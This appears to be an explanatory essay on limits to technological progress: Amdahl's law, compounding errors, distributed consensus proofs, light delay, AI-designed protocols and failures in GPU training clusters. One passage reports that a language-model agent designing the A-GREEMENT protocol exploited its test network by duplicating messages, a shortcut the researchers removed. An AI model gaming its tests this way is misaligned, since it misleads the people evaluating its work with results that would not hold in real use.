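# Bottlenecks to long-run technological progress and whether AI could remove them

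## What a bottleneck is, and what it would mean for AI to remove one

A bottleneck is the step or input that limits the speed of a whole process, so improving the other steps gains little. In a large technical project, the bottleneck could be the supply of skilled people, the time an experiment takes, the energy available, how fast separate teams or machines can share information, or how often parts break. Estimates of how fast technology could develop depend heavily on which of these limits a very capable AI could remove.

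The writer Magnus Vinding reduces much of the disagreement to two deliberately crude models. In one, the thinking ability of individual people is by far the main limit on technology. Once machines surpass people at enough of the skills that matter, they improve themselves, and the economy could double in months or weeks. In the other model, human thinking is one limit among many. Progress comes from interdependent tools, such as instruments, mines, power plants and chip factories, and better thinking speeds up only the part of the work that thinking was holding back. Growth continues roughly along its present trend, even after machines surpass people at every mental task.

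Vinding favors the many-limits model, and his evidence is mostly historical. Computers have outdone people at calculation since about 1950 and have taken on a growing share of research work. Yet by his figures the growth of the world economy fell from above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s, and productivity growth declined while the number of researchers rose. He calls each of these observations weak on its own. A good reply to them is that population growth slowed over the same decades, and that a workforce of AI systems would not need twenty years to raise and train each new member. Machines also took over only some of the tasks in this period, so the record can't show what would happen if they took over nearly all of them.

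*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, applies the same dispute to specific technologies. It examines the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's claim that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI separates this into two claims. The first, which the group considers plausible, is that AI that automates AI research might improve very quickly. The second is that enough of these AIs could then build the spacecraft in a couple of years, which is true only if a shortage of excellent workers is the main obstacle. The group complains that almost nobody has worked out how hard the spacecraft would be to build.

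In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Vinding's two models. He rejects both the view that AI would transform the world overnight and the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. More intelligence helps little when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He guesses that once intelligence is plentiful, the limits on progress would include the speed of the physical world, missing data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, constraints from human society, and the laws of physics.

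### Limits from waiting

Many of these systems are distributed systems, meaning separate machines or agents that work on one task by sending each other messages. Examples include a cluster of computers and a team of AI agents writing a program together. A coordination limit is a limit on speed or scale that arises because the parts must wait for, inform or agree with one another. A reliability limit arises because parts fail or return wrong results.

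The classic treatment of waiting comes from Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, who was arguing against colleagues in the field who hoped to gain speed by connecting many processors. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed in production runs were housekeeping, the management of data, and this appeared to be sequential by nature. Amdahl thought that a special-purpose system might halve the share but would hardly cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would then hold the gain to between five and seven times, whatever happened to the rest of the work. His paper has no equations. Textbooks now write the argument, under the name of Amdahl's law, as

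S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original work that an improvement affects, s is the factor by which that share speeds up, and S is the speedup of the whole job. If the improvement consists of adding workers who divide their share evenly, s is simply the number of workers.

Suppose a team can divide 95 percent of a job among its workers. Ten workers finish the job 6.9 times as fast as one worker, a hundred finish it 16.8 times as fast, and a thousand finish it 19.6 times as fast. Adding workers can never make the job more than 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5 percent still takes the same amount of time. Halving that time would raise the limit to 40 times.

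How much AI can help depends heavily on what the remainder consists of. A million extra copies of an AI system raise s but do not shorten the unshared 5 percent. A system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person shortens the unshared part too, if that part is thinking. If it is a wait for cells to divide, neither copies nor speed will help. The gain from AI therefore depends on the job's serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must come one after another, and on how much of that chain is limited by the speed of thinking.

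The formula also overstates the speedup, because it leaves out the overhead of coordination. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing one memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of a single processor, because something has to switch between them. They would deliver only about 1.8 times the performance, because they would sometimes need the same memory at once.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) extends this reasoning from computers to laboratories. He treats progress in a field as an average of the output of its many tasks. His main example uses the harmonic mean, which is dominated by slow tasks, as in Amdahl's law. Roughly a third of research spending goes to things other than labor. If all of that were spent on machines, and the machines became infinitely good at what they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as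 fast. Eliminating a third of the burden gives a factor of 1.5, and moving the money saved to the remaining tasks gives another 1.5. If infinitely good machines also took over a quarter of what human researchers do, progress could be at most 4 times as fast. If they took over 90 percent, the limit would be 225 times.

These ceilings depend on the choice of average. Jones supports his choice, the harmonic mean, by citing estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields, whose median lies near it. Those estimates, however, come from differences among people on research teams rather than among machines. He expects the answer to vary by field, because pure mathematics and software design consist almost wholly of thinking, while drug development and particle physics do not.

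### Limits from failure

If each step in a chain of n steps succeeds independently with probability q, and one failure ruins the result, then the whole chain succeeds with probability qⁿ. A chain of 1,000 steps that each succeed 99.9 percent of the time succeeds only about 37 percent of the time. For the same chain to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step can fail only about once in 100,000 attempts.

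Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) emphasize an encouraging side of the same arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a system gets each step right with probability q, the number of steps it can complete with success rate r is ln(r)/ln(q). For a 50 percent success rate, that is about 69 steps when q is 99 percent and about 6,900 when q is 99.99 percent. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely register on an ordinary test, makes the feasible task a hundred times as long.

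All this assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery, and real systems depart from each assumption. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. The best model was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Part of the reason was that earlier mistakes led to later ones. When the experimenters planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, its later answers got worse. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect.

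Recovery has the opposite effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a twenty-operation task that takes eighty operations because of repeated failures but still finishes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that runs tend to end either well or very badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict the trigger. So qⁿ is a fair first estimate for a chain without checks, but a poor one for a system that can notice its mistakes and go back.

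### How far and how fast

A ceiling on how far technology can go is a different thing from a ceiling on how fast it can get there, and the two need different evidence. Epoch AI recalls that in 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and that gunpowder would not do. He was right, and the first rocket reached space 41 years later. His equation settled what was possible. It had no term for the building and testing in between. (The group admits to having picked a success; a full list of such calculations might look much worse.)

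People can mistake either ceiling for the other. Vinding points out that solar cells can at most roughly double their present efficiency, and that signals already cross the Earth at close to the speed of light. These facts limit how far each technology can go, but they don't limit the number of solar panels, how fast factories could make them, or how fast more factories could be built. Conversely, showing that physics permits a near-light-speed probe gives no reason to expect one within two years of any particular milestone.

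An upper-bound forecast estimates the fastest possible progress, or the highest achievable level of technology, rather than the most likely outcome. Forecasters usually make one by listing the limits they know of and assuming that nothing else slows the work, so every limit they miss makes the forecast too fast. Estimates based on a detailed engineering plan can instead be too slow. If a billion AIs as good as human experts could carry out the plan in five years, a better plan might take less time. The true maximum lies between the two estimates, which can be very far apart.

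### Four things that can happen to a limit

The forecasts diverge largely because people mean different things when they say AI would "remove" a bottleneck. It helps to ask which of four outcomes applies to each limit.

AI may be unable to remove some limits. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth's surface, and no improvement in the computers at either end will shorten that. Amodei also cites the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, and he expects even very powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only marginally further ahead than people can. If a mathematical proof shows that no procedure can do something under certain conditions, a superintelligence will not find one that can. But the proof applies only under those conditions, and many limits that look like physics also depend on conditions.

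A limit may also be avoided by changing the task or its assumptions. The model case is *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988), which reported on three engineering simulations at Sandia National Laboratories in which the serial part was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work. For a problem of fixed size, Amdahl's formula allows such a job a speedup of roughly 110 to 200 times on 1,024 processors. The Sandia team got between 1,016 and 1,021 by letting the problem grow with the number of processors. Users with more processors typically ask for a finer grid or more time steps, which adds work that can be split among processors but leaves the start-up and other serial work about the same size. Amdahl's limit therefore doesn't constrain users who want a better simulation in the same time, though it still applies to anyone who needs the original problem solved sooner.

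Other limits remain, but people can work around them by using more time, energy or spare parts. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used extra model calls to work around the way errors accumulate over a long chain of steps. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs one disk at a time, which takes 1,048,575 moves with twenty disks. A language model that errs on 1 percent of moves should fail after about a hundred. The team gave each move to a fresh call of the model and repeated the question until one answer led every other by a fixed number of votes. By their formula, if each vote is right 99 percent of the time, a three-vote lead gives the full run about a one in three chance of success, and a four-vote lead gives it about 99 in 100. The four-vote lead takes roughly four times as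 many calls as asking once per move.

Redundancy helped a great deal there, but the conditions were favorable. The puzzle was already divided into steps, and the right answer to each step had to be more likely than any wrong one. Voting also doesn't protect against correlated failure, in which many parts fail at once from one cause. If every copy of a model shares a misconception, the wrong answer will win the vote. Meyerson and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by discarding answers that were badly formatted or otherwise suspect, which they took as signs of muddled reasoning.

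The remaining possibility is that the limit disappears because it came only from a shortage of skilled work. Cotra's claim requires this outcome nearly everywhere. Amodei argues for it in one part of biology, the invention of new tools and techniques. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but it took about 25 years for anyone to realize that it could edit genes at will. A small number of people make discoveries of this kind, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill is scarce. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could increase the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more. His inference is reasonable, but it rests on a few cases, and nobody has tested it at anything like the scale he has in mind. A shortage of talent can easily hide another limit that begins to matter only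 once talent is plentiful.

A single delay can involve several of these outcomes. A new drug may spend years in testing. Some of that time is spent waiting for the drug to act in living bodies, and there may be no faster way to learn its long-term effects. Some goes to animal experiments, which Amodei thinks better laboratory methods could eventually replace. Analysis and paperwork take more time, which abundant skilled work would cut to almost nothing, except where the law requires a wait. Legislators can change that requirement, however much intelligence is available in the laboratory.

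## Agreement between distant computers

Suppose a bank keeps copies of its accounts in New York and London, and a customer with $100 asks for $100 in both cities at the same moment. Unless the two computers agree on which request came first, the bank may pay out $200. Computer scientists call this kind of agreement consensus, meaning that all the working machines in a distributed system have settled on the same value. Since the 1970s, researchers have proved that several forms of consensus are impossible, so consensus is a good test of what more intelligence could change. Engineers have still built working systems by changing one of a proof's assumptions or accepting a weaker guarantee.

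### The two generals

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber first posed the oldest of these problems in 1975, according to *The Two Generals' Problem*, an online note. In *two generals and time machines*, an online guide, General Alice and General Bob have an enemy army between them and can communicate only by letters, any of which may go missing. They win only if they attack together. If Alice proposes an attack at dawn, she needs to know that Bob got the letter. Bob replies, but now he needs to know that his reply arrived, and so on.

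No fixed procedure ends this regress. Suppose one guaranteed that the generals always act alike, and that they attack if both want to and every letter arrives. If the last letter to arrive in such a case were lost, along with anything sent after it, its sender would see no difference and still attack, so the recipient would have to attack too. Repeating this argument for each earlier letter shows that both would attack even if no letters arrived. But then Bob would also attack if Alice wanted to retreat, since he would see no difference, and Alice would have to join him. If Bob wanted to retreat as well, Alice would see no difference, so both would attack although neither wanted to.

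The proof rules out certainty, but Alice and Bob can still come very close to it. If each letter has an even chance of arriving, independently of the others, Alice can send a hundred copies and attack, and the chance that Bob receives none of them is less than one in 10³⁰. This calculation fails if the losses are not independent. For example, an enemy who closes the only road stops all hundred letters at once.

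### What the later proofs rule out

The generals fail because letters go missing. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, showed that agreement can fail even if every message arrives. In their model each machine starts with a 0 or a 1, and the machines must settle on one of the two. The network delivers every message exactly once but may take any length of time over it. Machines may run at any speed, have no synchronized clocks, and have no way to distinguish a machine that has stopped from one that is very slow. Each follows a fixed program with no random choices. Under these conditions, if even one machine may stop without warning, no protocol can guarantee both that machines never decide differently and that some machine eventually decides. (A protocol that always picks 0 doesn't count.)

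The proof constructs a run that never reaches a decision. The system is undecided if it could still end at either value, depending on the order of events. Some starting position must be undecided. If none were, some positions would always lead to 0 and others always to 1. Any starting position can be turned into any other by changing one machine's value at a time, so two positions that differ in only one machine would have to lead to opposite results. But if that machine stopped before sending anything, the others could run identically from both positions and reach the same result, which is a contradiction.

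Fischer and colleagues then show that from any undecided state, the network can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the system undecided. Otherwise the result would depend on one step by one machine. If that machine stopped, the rest would have to decide without knowing whether it had taken the step. Repeating this delivers every message without ever producing a decision.

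Such a run needs unlucky timing at every step, forever. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result did not rule out such problems being "solved" in practice. They recommended more realistic assumptions about timing, or a weaker demand, such as requiring only that a decision be reached with probability 1.

Machines can also fail by sending false information instead of stopping. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) allowed a faulty machine to give different values to different neighbors and to misreport what it had heard. Their model assumes that messages between any two machines arrive reliably and almost at once, so timing is not an obstacle, and that the recipient always knows who sent them. Under these assumptions, n machines can reach agreement despite f such faults if, and only if, n ≥ 3f + 1. Tolerating one faulty machine therefore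 requires a total of four, and tolerating ten requires 31. Before the paper was published, people had generally assumed that three machines could tolerate one faulty one.

Three machines are too few to handle one liar. If C is the liar, it can send the value 1 to A and the value 2 to B. When A and B exchange what they received, B reports a 2 from C, and A cannot tell whether B or C is lying. B has the same problem. Adding a fourth machine solves it. Each machine announces its value in the first round and passes on what it received in the second. Every honest machine then has three reports of each other machine's value and takes the majority, or an agreed default if there is none. The general procedure takes f + 1 rounds for f liars.

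The 3f + 1 bound disappears if machines can sign their messages with signatures that nobody else can forge. A liar can then withhold a message but cannot alter one undetected, and Pease and colleagues prove that the honest machines can agree however many liars there are. A system that acts on a majority vote still needs 2f + 1 machines, so that the honest ones outnumber the rest. Greater intelligence could make agreement harder, since an attacker able to forge signatures would bring the 3f + 1 bound back.

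The CAP theorem, named for consistency, availability and partition tolerance, is the closest result to the bank's problem. Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, conjectured it in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved a precise version in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Consistency here means that the system behaves as though a single machine held the data and handled requests one at a time. Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. If the network may lose any number of messages, no system can guarantee both properties for shared data.

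The proof is short and starts with a network that loses every message between two groups of machines. A customer changes a value in one group, and availability requires the change to go through. Another customer then asks the second group for the value. That group must answer, and since it never received the change, it returns the old value. Clocks and a known limit on delays do not solve this problem if messages can still be lost. They do allow a system that returns out-of-date answers only when messages have been lost, which Gilbert and Lynch prove impossible without clocks.

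The theorem allows a system to be both consistent and available whenever the network works. Many people remember it as "pick any two" of the three properties and conclude that an available system has to abandon consistency. Course notes from the University of Washington list this as the usual misinterpretation of the theorem, which is much less general than its reputation suggests.

In each of these proofs, the obstacle is information that has not arrived, and none of the proofs depends on machines being slow or simple. The machines in Fischer and colleagues' model have unlimited memory, and Gilbert and Lynch's definition of availability does not limit how long a machine may compute before it answers.

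### How working systems get by

Most large databases reach agreement by majority vote. The best-known methods are Paxos, which Leslie Lamport published in 1998, and Raft, which Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout designed in 2014 to be easier to understand. Usually one machine acts as leader and proposes the next entry in a shared log. The others record the entry and acknowledge it, and it becomes final once a majority has recorded it. If the leader fails, a new one must first get replies from a majority. Any two majorities share at least one machine, so at least one of the machines that reply has the final entry. A group of five machines can therefore keep working after two fail.

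In Raft, a machine that receives no message from the leader for a randomly chosen interval, between 150 and 300 milliseconds in Ongaro and Ousterhout's example, treats the leader as failed and starts an election. The random choice makes it unlikely that several machines will repeatedly start elections at the same time and split the vote. The leader may only be slow, but an unnecessary election just causes a delay and never produces two conflicting decisions.

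These systems avoid Fischer and colleagues' theorem by changing its assumption about timing. They assume that delays will eventually stay below the timeouts, and they may stall until that happens. They avoid the 3f + 1 bound by assuming that machines may crash but do not send false messages. The CAP theorem still applies. When the network splits, the side without a majority stops accepting changes, so the system stays consistent but loses availability on that side. The two generals problem causes little trouble because the generals had to act at the same hour, while a database can proceed without a cut-off machine and let it catch up later.

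Google's Spanner database adds a stronger assumption about clocks. Two clocks never agree perfectly, but Google fitted its data centers with GPS receivers and atomic clocks that give each machine the time and a bound on its error. In the 2012 paper on Spanner, James Corbett, Jeffrey Dean and colleagues put this error at roughly 1 to 7 milliseconds. Spanner waits until a transaction's timestamp is certainly in the past everywhere before it shows anyone the result. Every later transaction then gets a later timestamp, even on another continent, and a reader can see the whole database as it stood at one moment without locking any data.

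Spanner still uses Paxos to record changes, so the few milliseconds of waiting add to the time spent sending messages between sites. If a clock's error exceeded its bound, Spanner could put changes in the wrong order. The CAP theorem also still applies. Brewer, by then at Google, wrote in 2017 that Spanner gives up availability when the network splits, and that users seldom notice because Google's private network seldom splits.

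### The delay of light

New York and London are about 5,570 km apart, and light in glass fiber travels about 200,000 km a second, so a message and its reply take at least 56 milliseconds. If each agreement has to wait for the previous one, computers in the two cities can reach about 18 a second. A signal traveling the same route through air or a vacuum would take about 37 milliseconds there and back, so better cables could raise the rate to at most about 27 a second.

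The same calculation works at larger scales. The last row of the table uses the scale of a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of solar collectors around the Sun.

| Sites | One way | Round trip | Agreements, if each waits for the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and London, in fiber | 28 ms | 56 ms | 18 per second |
| Opposite points on Earth, in fiber | 100 ms | 200 ms | 5 per second |
| Earth and Mars, at their closest | 3 min | 6 min | 10 per hour |
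| Earth and Mars, at their farthest | 22 min | 44 min | 1.4 per hour |
| Opposite sides of a sphere the size of Earth's orbit | 16.6 min | 33 min | 1.8 per hour |

These rates apply only to chains of decisions in which each depends on the one before. Independent decisions can overlap, and one agreement can cover thousands of requests. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) measured a protocol called SwiftPaxos on an emulated network of widely separated sites. Each request took 196 milliseconds on average, but requests were arriving at 20,000 a second, so nearly 4,000 were in progress at any moment.

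Placing most of the voting machines on Earth also helps, because people there can then reach agreement without waiting for Mars. Someone on Mars who wants to change the shared record still waits at least six minutes, and a disaster on Earth could stop the whole system. Engineers can choose who waits and which failures the system survives, but they can't remove the delay between the planets.

Faster thinking makes the delay more of a burden. To a mind running a thousand times as fast as a person, a signal's round trip between New York and London would feel like 56 seconds, and the shortest round trip to Mars would feel like about four days. Anders Sandberg's 1999 paper on "Jupiter brains", computers the size of planets, treats this delay as one of the basic physical limits on very large computers. Jupiter is about 140,000 km across, so light needs almost half a second to cross it. A processor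 that carries out a billion steps a second would finish about 470 million of them before a signal arrived from the far side, and one ten times as fast would finish ten times as many.

Such a computer could still do a great deal of work if most of it stayed local. It would behave more like a large population of fast minds than like a single one, with messages from distant parts arriving late. Packing the parts closer together shortens the delay but makes waste heat harder to remove. The speed of light is fixed, but how closely the parts can be packed depends on the technology.

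### Work that needs no agreement

If waiting for agreement takes too long, a designer can try to make the computers agree less often. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) reports that state-of-the-art stores for simple data on multiprocessor machines could spend 90 percent of their time waiting for coordination. Anna, a store that worked without coordination, ran more than a hundred times as fast. The paper also explains a theorem about which programs can work this way.

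They illustrate this with two tasks that look almost alike. The first is finding deadlocks in a database, where one transaction waits for a second that is waiting for the first. To find deadlocks that span several machines, the machines send each other lists of which transactions are waiting for which. Any machine that finds a closed loop can report a deadlock immediately, because no further information will make the loop go away. The second task is finding unused memory, which also means searching a network of references spread over several machines, but for objects that nothing refers to. Even if a machine has received no report of a reference to an object, one could still be on its way from another machine, so it has to establish that it has received every report before it deletes anything.

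The difference is that more information can reveal new deadlocks but never rule out one already found, whereas it can show that an object thought to be unused is in use. Hellerstein and Alvaro call a program P monotonic if, whenever the inputs S are part of a larger set T, the outputs P(S) are part of P(T). The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") is that a program has a consistent implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Consistency here is weaker than in the CAP theorem. It requires that the final result not depend on the order in which messages arrive, but a machine may still show old data for a while. Machines running a monotonic program still send each other data, which takes time to travel, but they never have to stop and check whether the others have finished.

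The original proof covered a restricted class of database queries. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends it to functions between any ordered sets of inputs and outputs, and to systems that may choose among several permitted outputs. The CAP theorem of Gilbert and Lynch follows from the extended version. Hellerstein gives the example of an election with three voters. Once two ballots for the same candidate have arrived, any machine can announce the winner, because the third ballot can't change the result. If the two ballots are for different candidates, a final announcement that nobody has a majority is unsafe until someone closes the polls. Hellerstein calls closing the polls a commitment, a decision that permanently rules out some possible outcomes. Locks and consensus protocols exist to enforce such decisions.

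Good design can shrink the part of a program that needs commitments. Amazon's engineers built a shopping cart that several servers could update in any order, and only the checkout needed coordination. A common technique for such carts records additions in one growing list and deletions in another, so that nothing has to be removed from the first. Later work removed coordination from checkout too, by having the customer's browser send a list of all its earlier changes. Each server then waits to finalize the checkout until it has processed every change on the list.

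A very capable AI could probably find many more redesigns like this, since existing software coordinates where it doesn't need to, but it could not redesign every task this way. Two customers who want the last seat on a flight can't both have it, and each wants a final answer. An airline can sell the seat twice and compensate one of them, or assign every seat to one sales office in advance, but both options change what it promises.

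### Identical copies

Unlike human colleagues, AI systems can run as exact copies, which suggests a way around the delay. If the computers in New York and London ran the same AI, each could work out what the other would do and act accordingly, without sending a message.

This doesn't work for the bank, because the New York copy knows exactly how its twin would handle a withdrawal in London but not whether anyone has walked into the London branch. Gilbert and Lynch's proof relies on the same missing information, and it holds whether the machines run the same program or different ones. If the messages between them are lost, the machines on the reading side receive the same information whether or not someone has changed the value on the other side. They can't work out whether it has changed, even if they know exactly how the other machines reason.

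Ordinary replicated databases already consist of identical copies. As Burgelin and colleagues explain, the standard design treats the service as a deterministic machine, in which the current state and the next command determine both the new state and the reply. Paxos and Raft exist to give every copy the same commands in the same order, which is enough to keep the copies identical without comparing results.

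Being identical does help copies coordinate. They can settle on a rule in advance, for instance that the London copy decides about accounts opened in London. If two copies have seen the same evidence, each can infer the other's plan. They can also exchange raw observations without discussing what to conclude from them. If a copy can usually guess what its twin has seen, it can act on the guess and undo the action if the guess was wrong. This is useful for editing a document but not for handing out cash. In each case the copies need fewer messages about how to interpret events, but they still have to send each other news of the events.

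### What AI has improved so far

AI has already made some coordination software faster. The early gains were in scheduling, which means deciding which machine does which job and when. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve starts with a problem, a working program and a way to score it. Language models propose changes to the program, and the system keeps a varied collection of the best versions to change further. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule found this way recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The rule reduces waste on machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, while another goes unused.

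Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, tried OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, on a range of computer-systems problems. One was how to finish a job by a deadline on rented machines that are cheap but may become unavailable at any moment. The best published method tracked whether the job was ahead of schedule. After 400 rounds, which took five hours and cost less than $20, OpenEvolve produced a method that also tracked how stable the cheap machines had recently been. The new method saved 7 percent more than the published one on average, and up to 16.7 percent more on individual workloads. On a problem of ordering database transactions as they arrive, OpenEvolve only rediscovered the best known method. On one of the 11 tasks, compressing a model's weights, it did worse than the existing method.

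Cheng and colleagues attribute these successes to fast and reliable checking. A simulator can score a schedule quickly, and a bad schedule usually wastes money without corrupting data. Agreement protocols are harder to check because an error may appear only when messages arrive in a rare order. *HakiCC* (2026), a system that uses language models to design rules for simultaneous database transactions, produced ten competitive sets of rules. Tests are the only evidence that these rules are correct, and extending the system to distributed protocols remains future work. In *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026), language models asked for a consensus protocol with known timing answered correctly on the first attempt by naming a published algorithm. They had more trouble with a slightly unusual variant of another problem, in which machines must jointly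 accept or cancel a transaction.

Burgelin and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, went further with A-GREEMENT, which they believe is the first consensus protocol that a language-model agent designed and implemented. The agent combined published ideas in a new way. The protocol sorts data by how often people use it. For heavily used data, a machine near the readers can keep answering while a change is pending. Changes to rarely used data skip the leader and go straight to a majority of the machines. Machines near the readers hold leases, which are temporary permissions to answer without checking with other machines. These leases depend on the machines' clocks drifting apart only slowly.

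On emulated networks of five or nine machines, A-GREEMENT cut the average delay compared with the best existing protocol by 12.2 percent when half the requests were changes and by 33.3 percent when 5 percent were. In the half-and-half test, it roughly halved the time for a read, from 115.0 to 56.5 milliseconds, but raised the time for a change from 115.2 to 145.4 milliseconds, and the slowest 1 percent of requests also got slower. Much of the gain therefore came from moving delay from reads to changes, which is worthwhile if reads are more common than changes.

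The search, including a formal proof about a model of the protocol, took about 24 hours and an estimated $199 of computing. These figures exclude much of the human work, such as preparing a library of existing protocols, a software framework and the definitions of correctness. A general coding agent with the same underlying model but without this preparation reduced SwiftPaxos's delay only from 196 to 180 milliseconds, and several of its attempts stopped serving users even though a majority of machines had survived. The comparison is rough because that agent also lacked the code of two protocols that A-GREEMENT builds on.

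Even the prepared agent found a shortcut that the researchers had to remove. Their test network gave every message its own random delay, so the agent sent each request twice and used whichever copy arrived first. On a real network, two messages sent together to the same place would rarely arrive out of order, so sending a second copy would save almost no time. The researchers also removed a flaw that the agent had copied from an earlier protocol.

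Burgelin and colleagues had aimed for a protocol in which a read normally needs one trip to a nearby machine and a change needs one round trip to a majority of machines. They call this essentially optimal. A-GREEMENT meets this goal for reads and for changes to rarely used data. It still assumes that machines may crash but do not send false messages, that a majority stays available, and that message delays eventually stay below the timeouts.

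## Computing clusters built from parts that fail

The largest AI training runs use tens of thousands of chips at once, and some part of such a cluster breaks every few hours. The maximum useful size of these clusters depends on their fault tolerance, which is a system's ability to keep giving correct results while some of its parts fail. For example, a replicated database running on five machines can tolerate two failures.

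### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable computer from components that sometimes give wrong answers. His 1956 paper, "Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components", relied on majority votes. Suppose three copies of a component do the same calculation, and each errs with probability p. The vote is wrong if exactly two copies err, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³, for a total of 3p² − 2p³. Tripling the hardware therefore cuts an error rate of 1 percent to about 0.03 percent, a 34-fold improvement.

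Each further pair of copies divides the error rate by nearly 30, so long computations need few extra copies. If the copies vote on every step, 11 are enough to give a computation of a million steps a 99 percent chance of finishing without an error. A computation of a trillion steps needs 19 copies for the same chance.

This calculation assumes perfect voters, but voters are components that can fail too. If a single voter delivers the result and errs 1 percent of the time, the result will be wrong about 1 percent of the time, however many copies vote. Von Neumann avoided this by never reducing the copies to one. In his scheme, which *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) outlines, many copies of the computation run in parallel. After each stage, each voter in a layer takes the majority of a random group of copies, and its vote becomes the input to one copy of the next stage.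 Some voters err, but the next layer corrects most of their mistakes.

The scheme works only if the components' error rate is below a limit, which is one in six for voters with three inputs. Above that rate, each layer of voting adds more errors than it removes, and the copies end up no better than coin tosses. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) cites a later result that, below the limit, the number of copies need only grow with the logarithm of the circuit's size. The result assumes that each component fails at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the others. So if faults are independent and rare enough, unreliable parts make a large computer more expensive but don't limit its size.

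### Why one failure stops a training run

AI companies rarely use voting to train models. It would at least triple the cost of a run, and most failures are easy to notice because the program crashes or hangs. It is cheaper to save the state of the run regularly and go back to the last save when something breaks.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In each step, groups of GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic) process different portions of the data and calculate how the parameters should change. The groups then average these changes, and no group starts the next step until the average is ready, so one failed GPU can hold up all the others.

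*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a report by the technology company Meta, records such failures in unusual detail. Over 54 days, the training of its largest model stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all of the stops, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) puts the size of Meta's cluster at 16,384 GPUs and reports that the Chinese company ByteDance reached 97 percent over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

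At Meta's rate, each GPU accounted for one unexpected stop every 5.8 years. Training on a million GPUs of the same quality would stop about every three minutes. Failure rates vary widely between clusters. Training for Meta's earlier OPT model ran on 992 GPUs and stopped more than 40 times in two weeks, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). That is more than one stop per GPU per year.

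Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), who mostly work at Meta, report more recent figures in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs was interrupted 2.3 times per 1,000 servers per day. Faulty GPU computation had once been the leading cause, but it fell to fourth place, behind memory faults and other causes, after engineers fixed specific faults and removed malfunctioning chips.

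| Cluster | GPUs | Time between unexpected stops | Years per GPU for each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, OPT | 992 | about 8 hours | under 1 |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Meta, recurring job (2026), if servers hold 8 GPUs | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Meta, estimate for a larger cluster (2026) | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 |
| Hypothetical, at Llama 3's rate | 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 5.8 |

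The two 2026 figures are inconsistent. At the 32,000-GPU job's failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes and don't explain the difference. The figure for a million GPUs could therefore easily be off by a factor of three.

### How often to save

Frequent saves take up time, while infrequent ones mean that more work has to be repeated after a failure. Let C be the time a save takes, T the interval between saves, and M the average time between failures. Saving uses a fraction C/T of the cluster's time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so the repeated work uses another T/2M. The total is smallest when

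T = √(2CM)

This is the Young-Daly rule, which John Young published in 1974 and John Daly refined in 2006. At the best interval, the two losses are equal and add up to √(2C/M).

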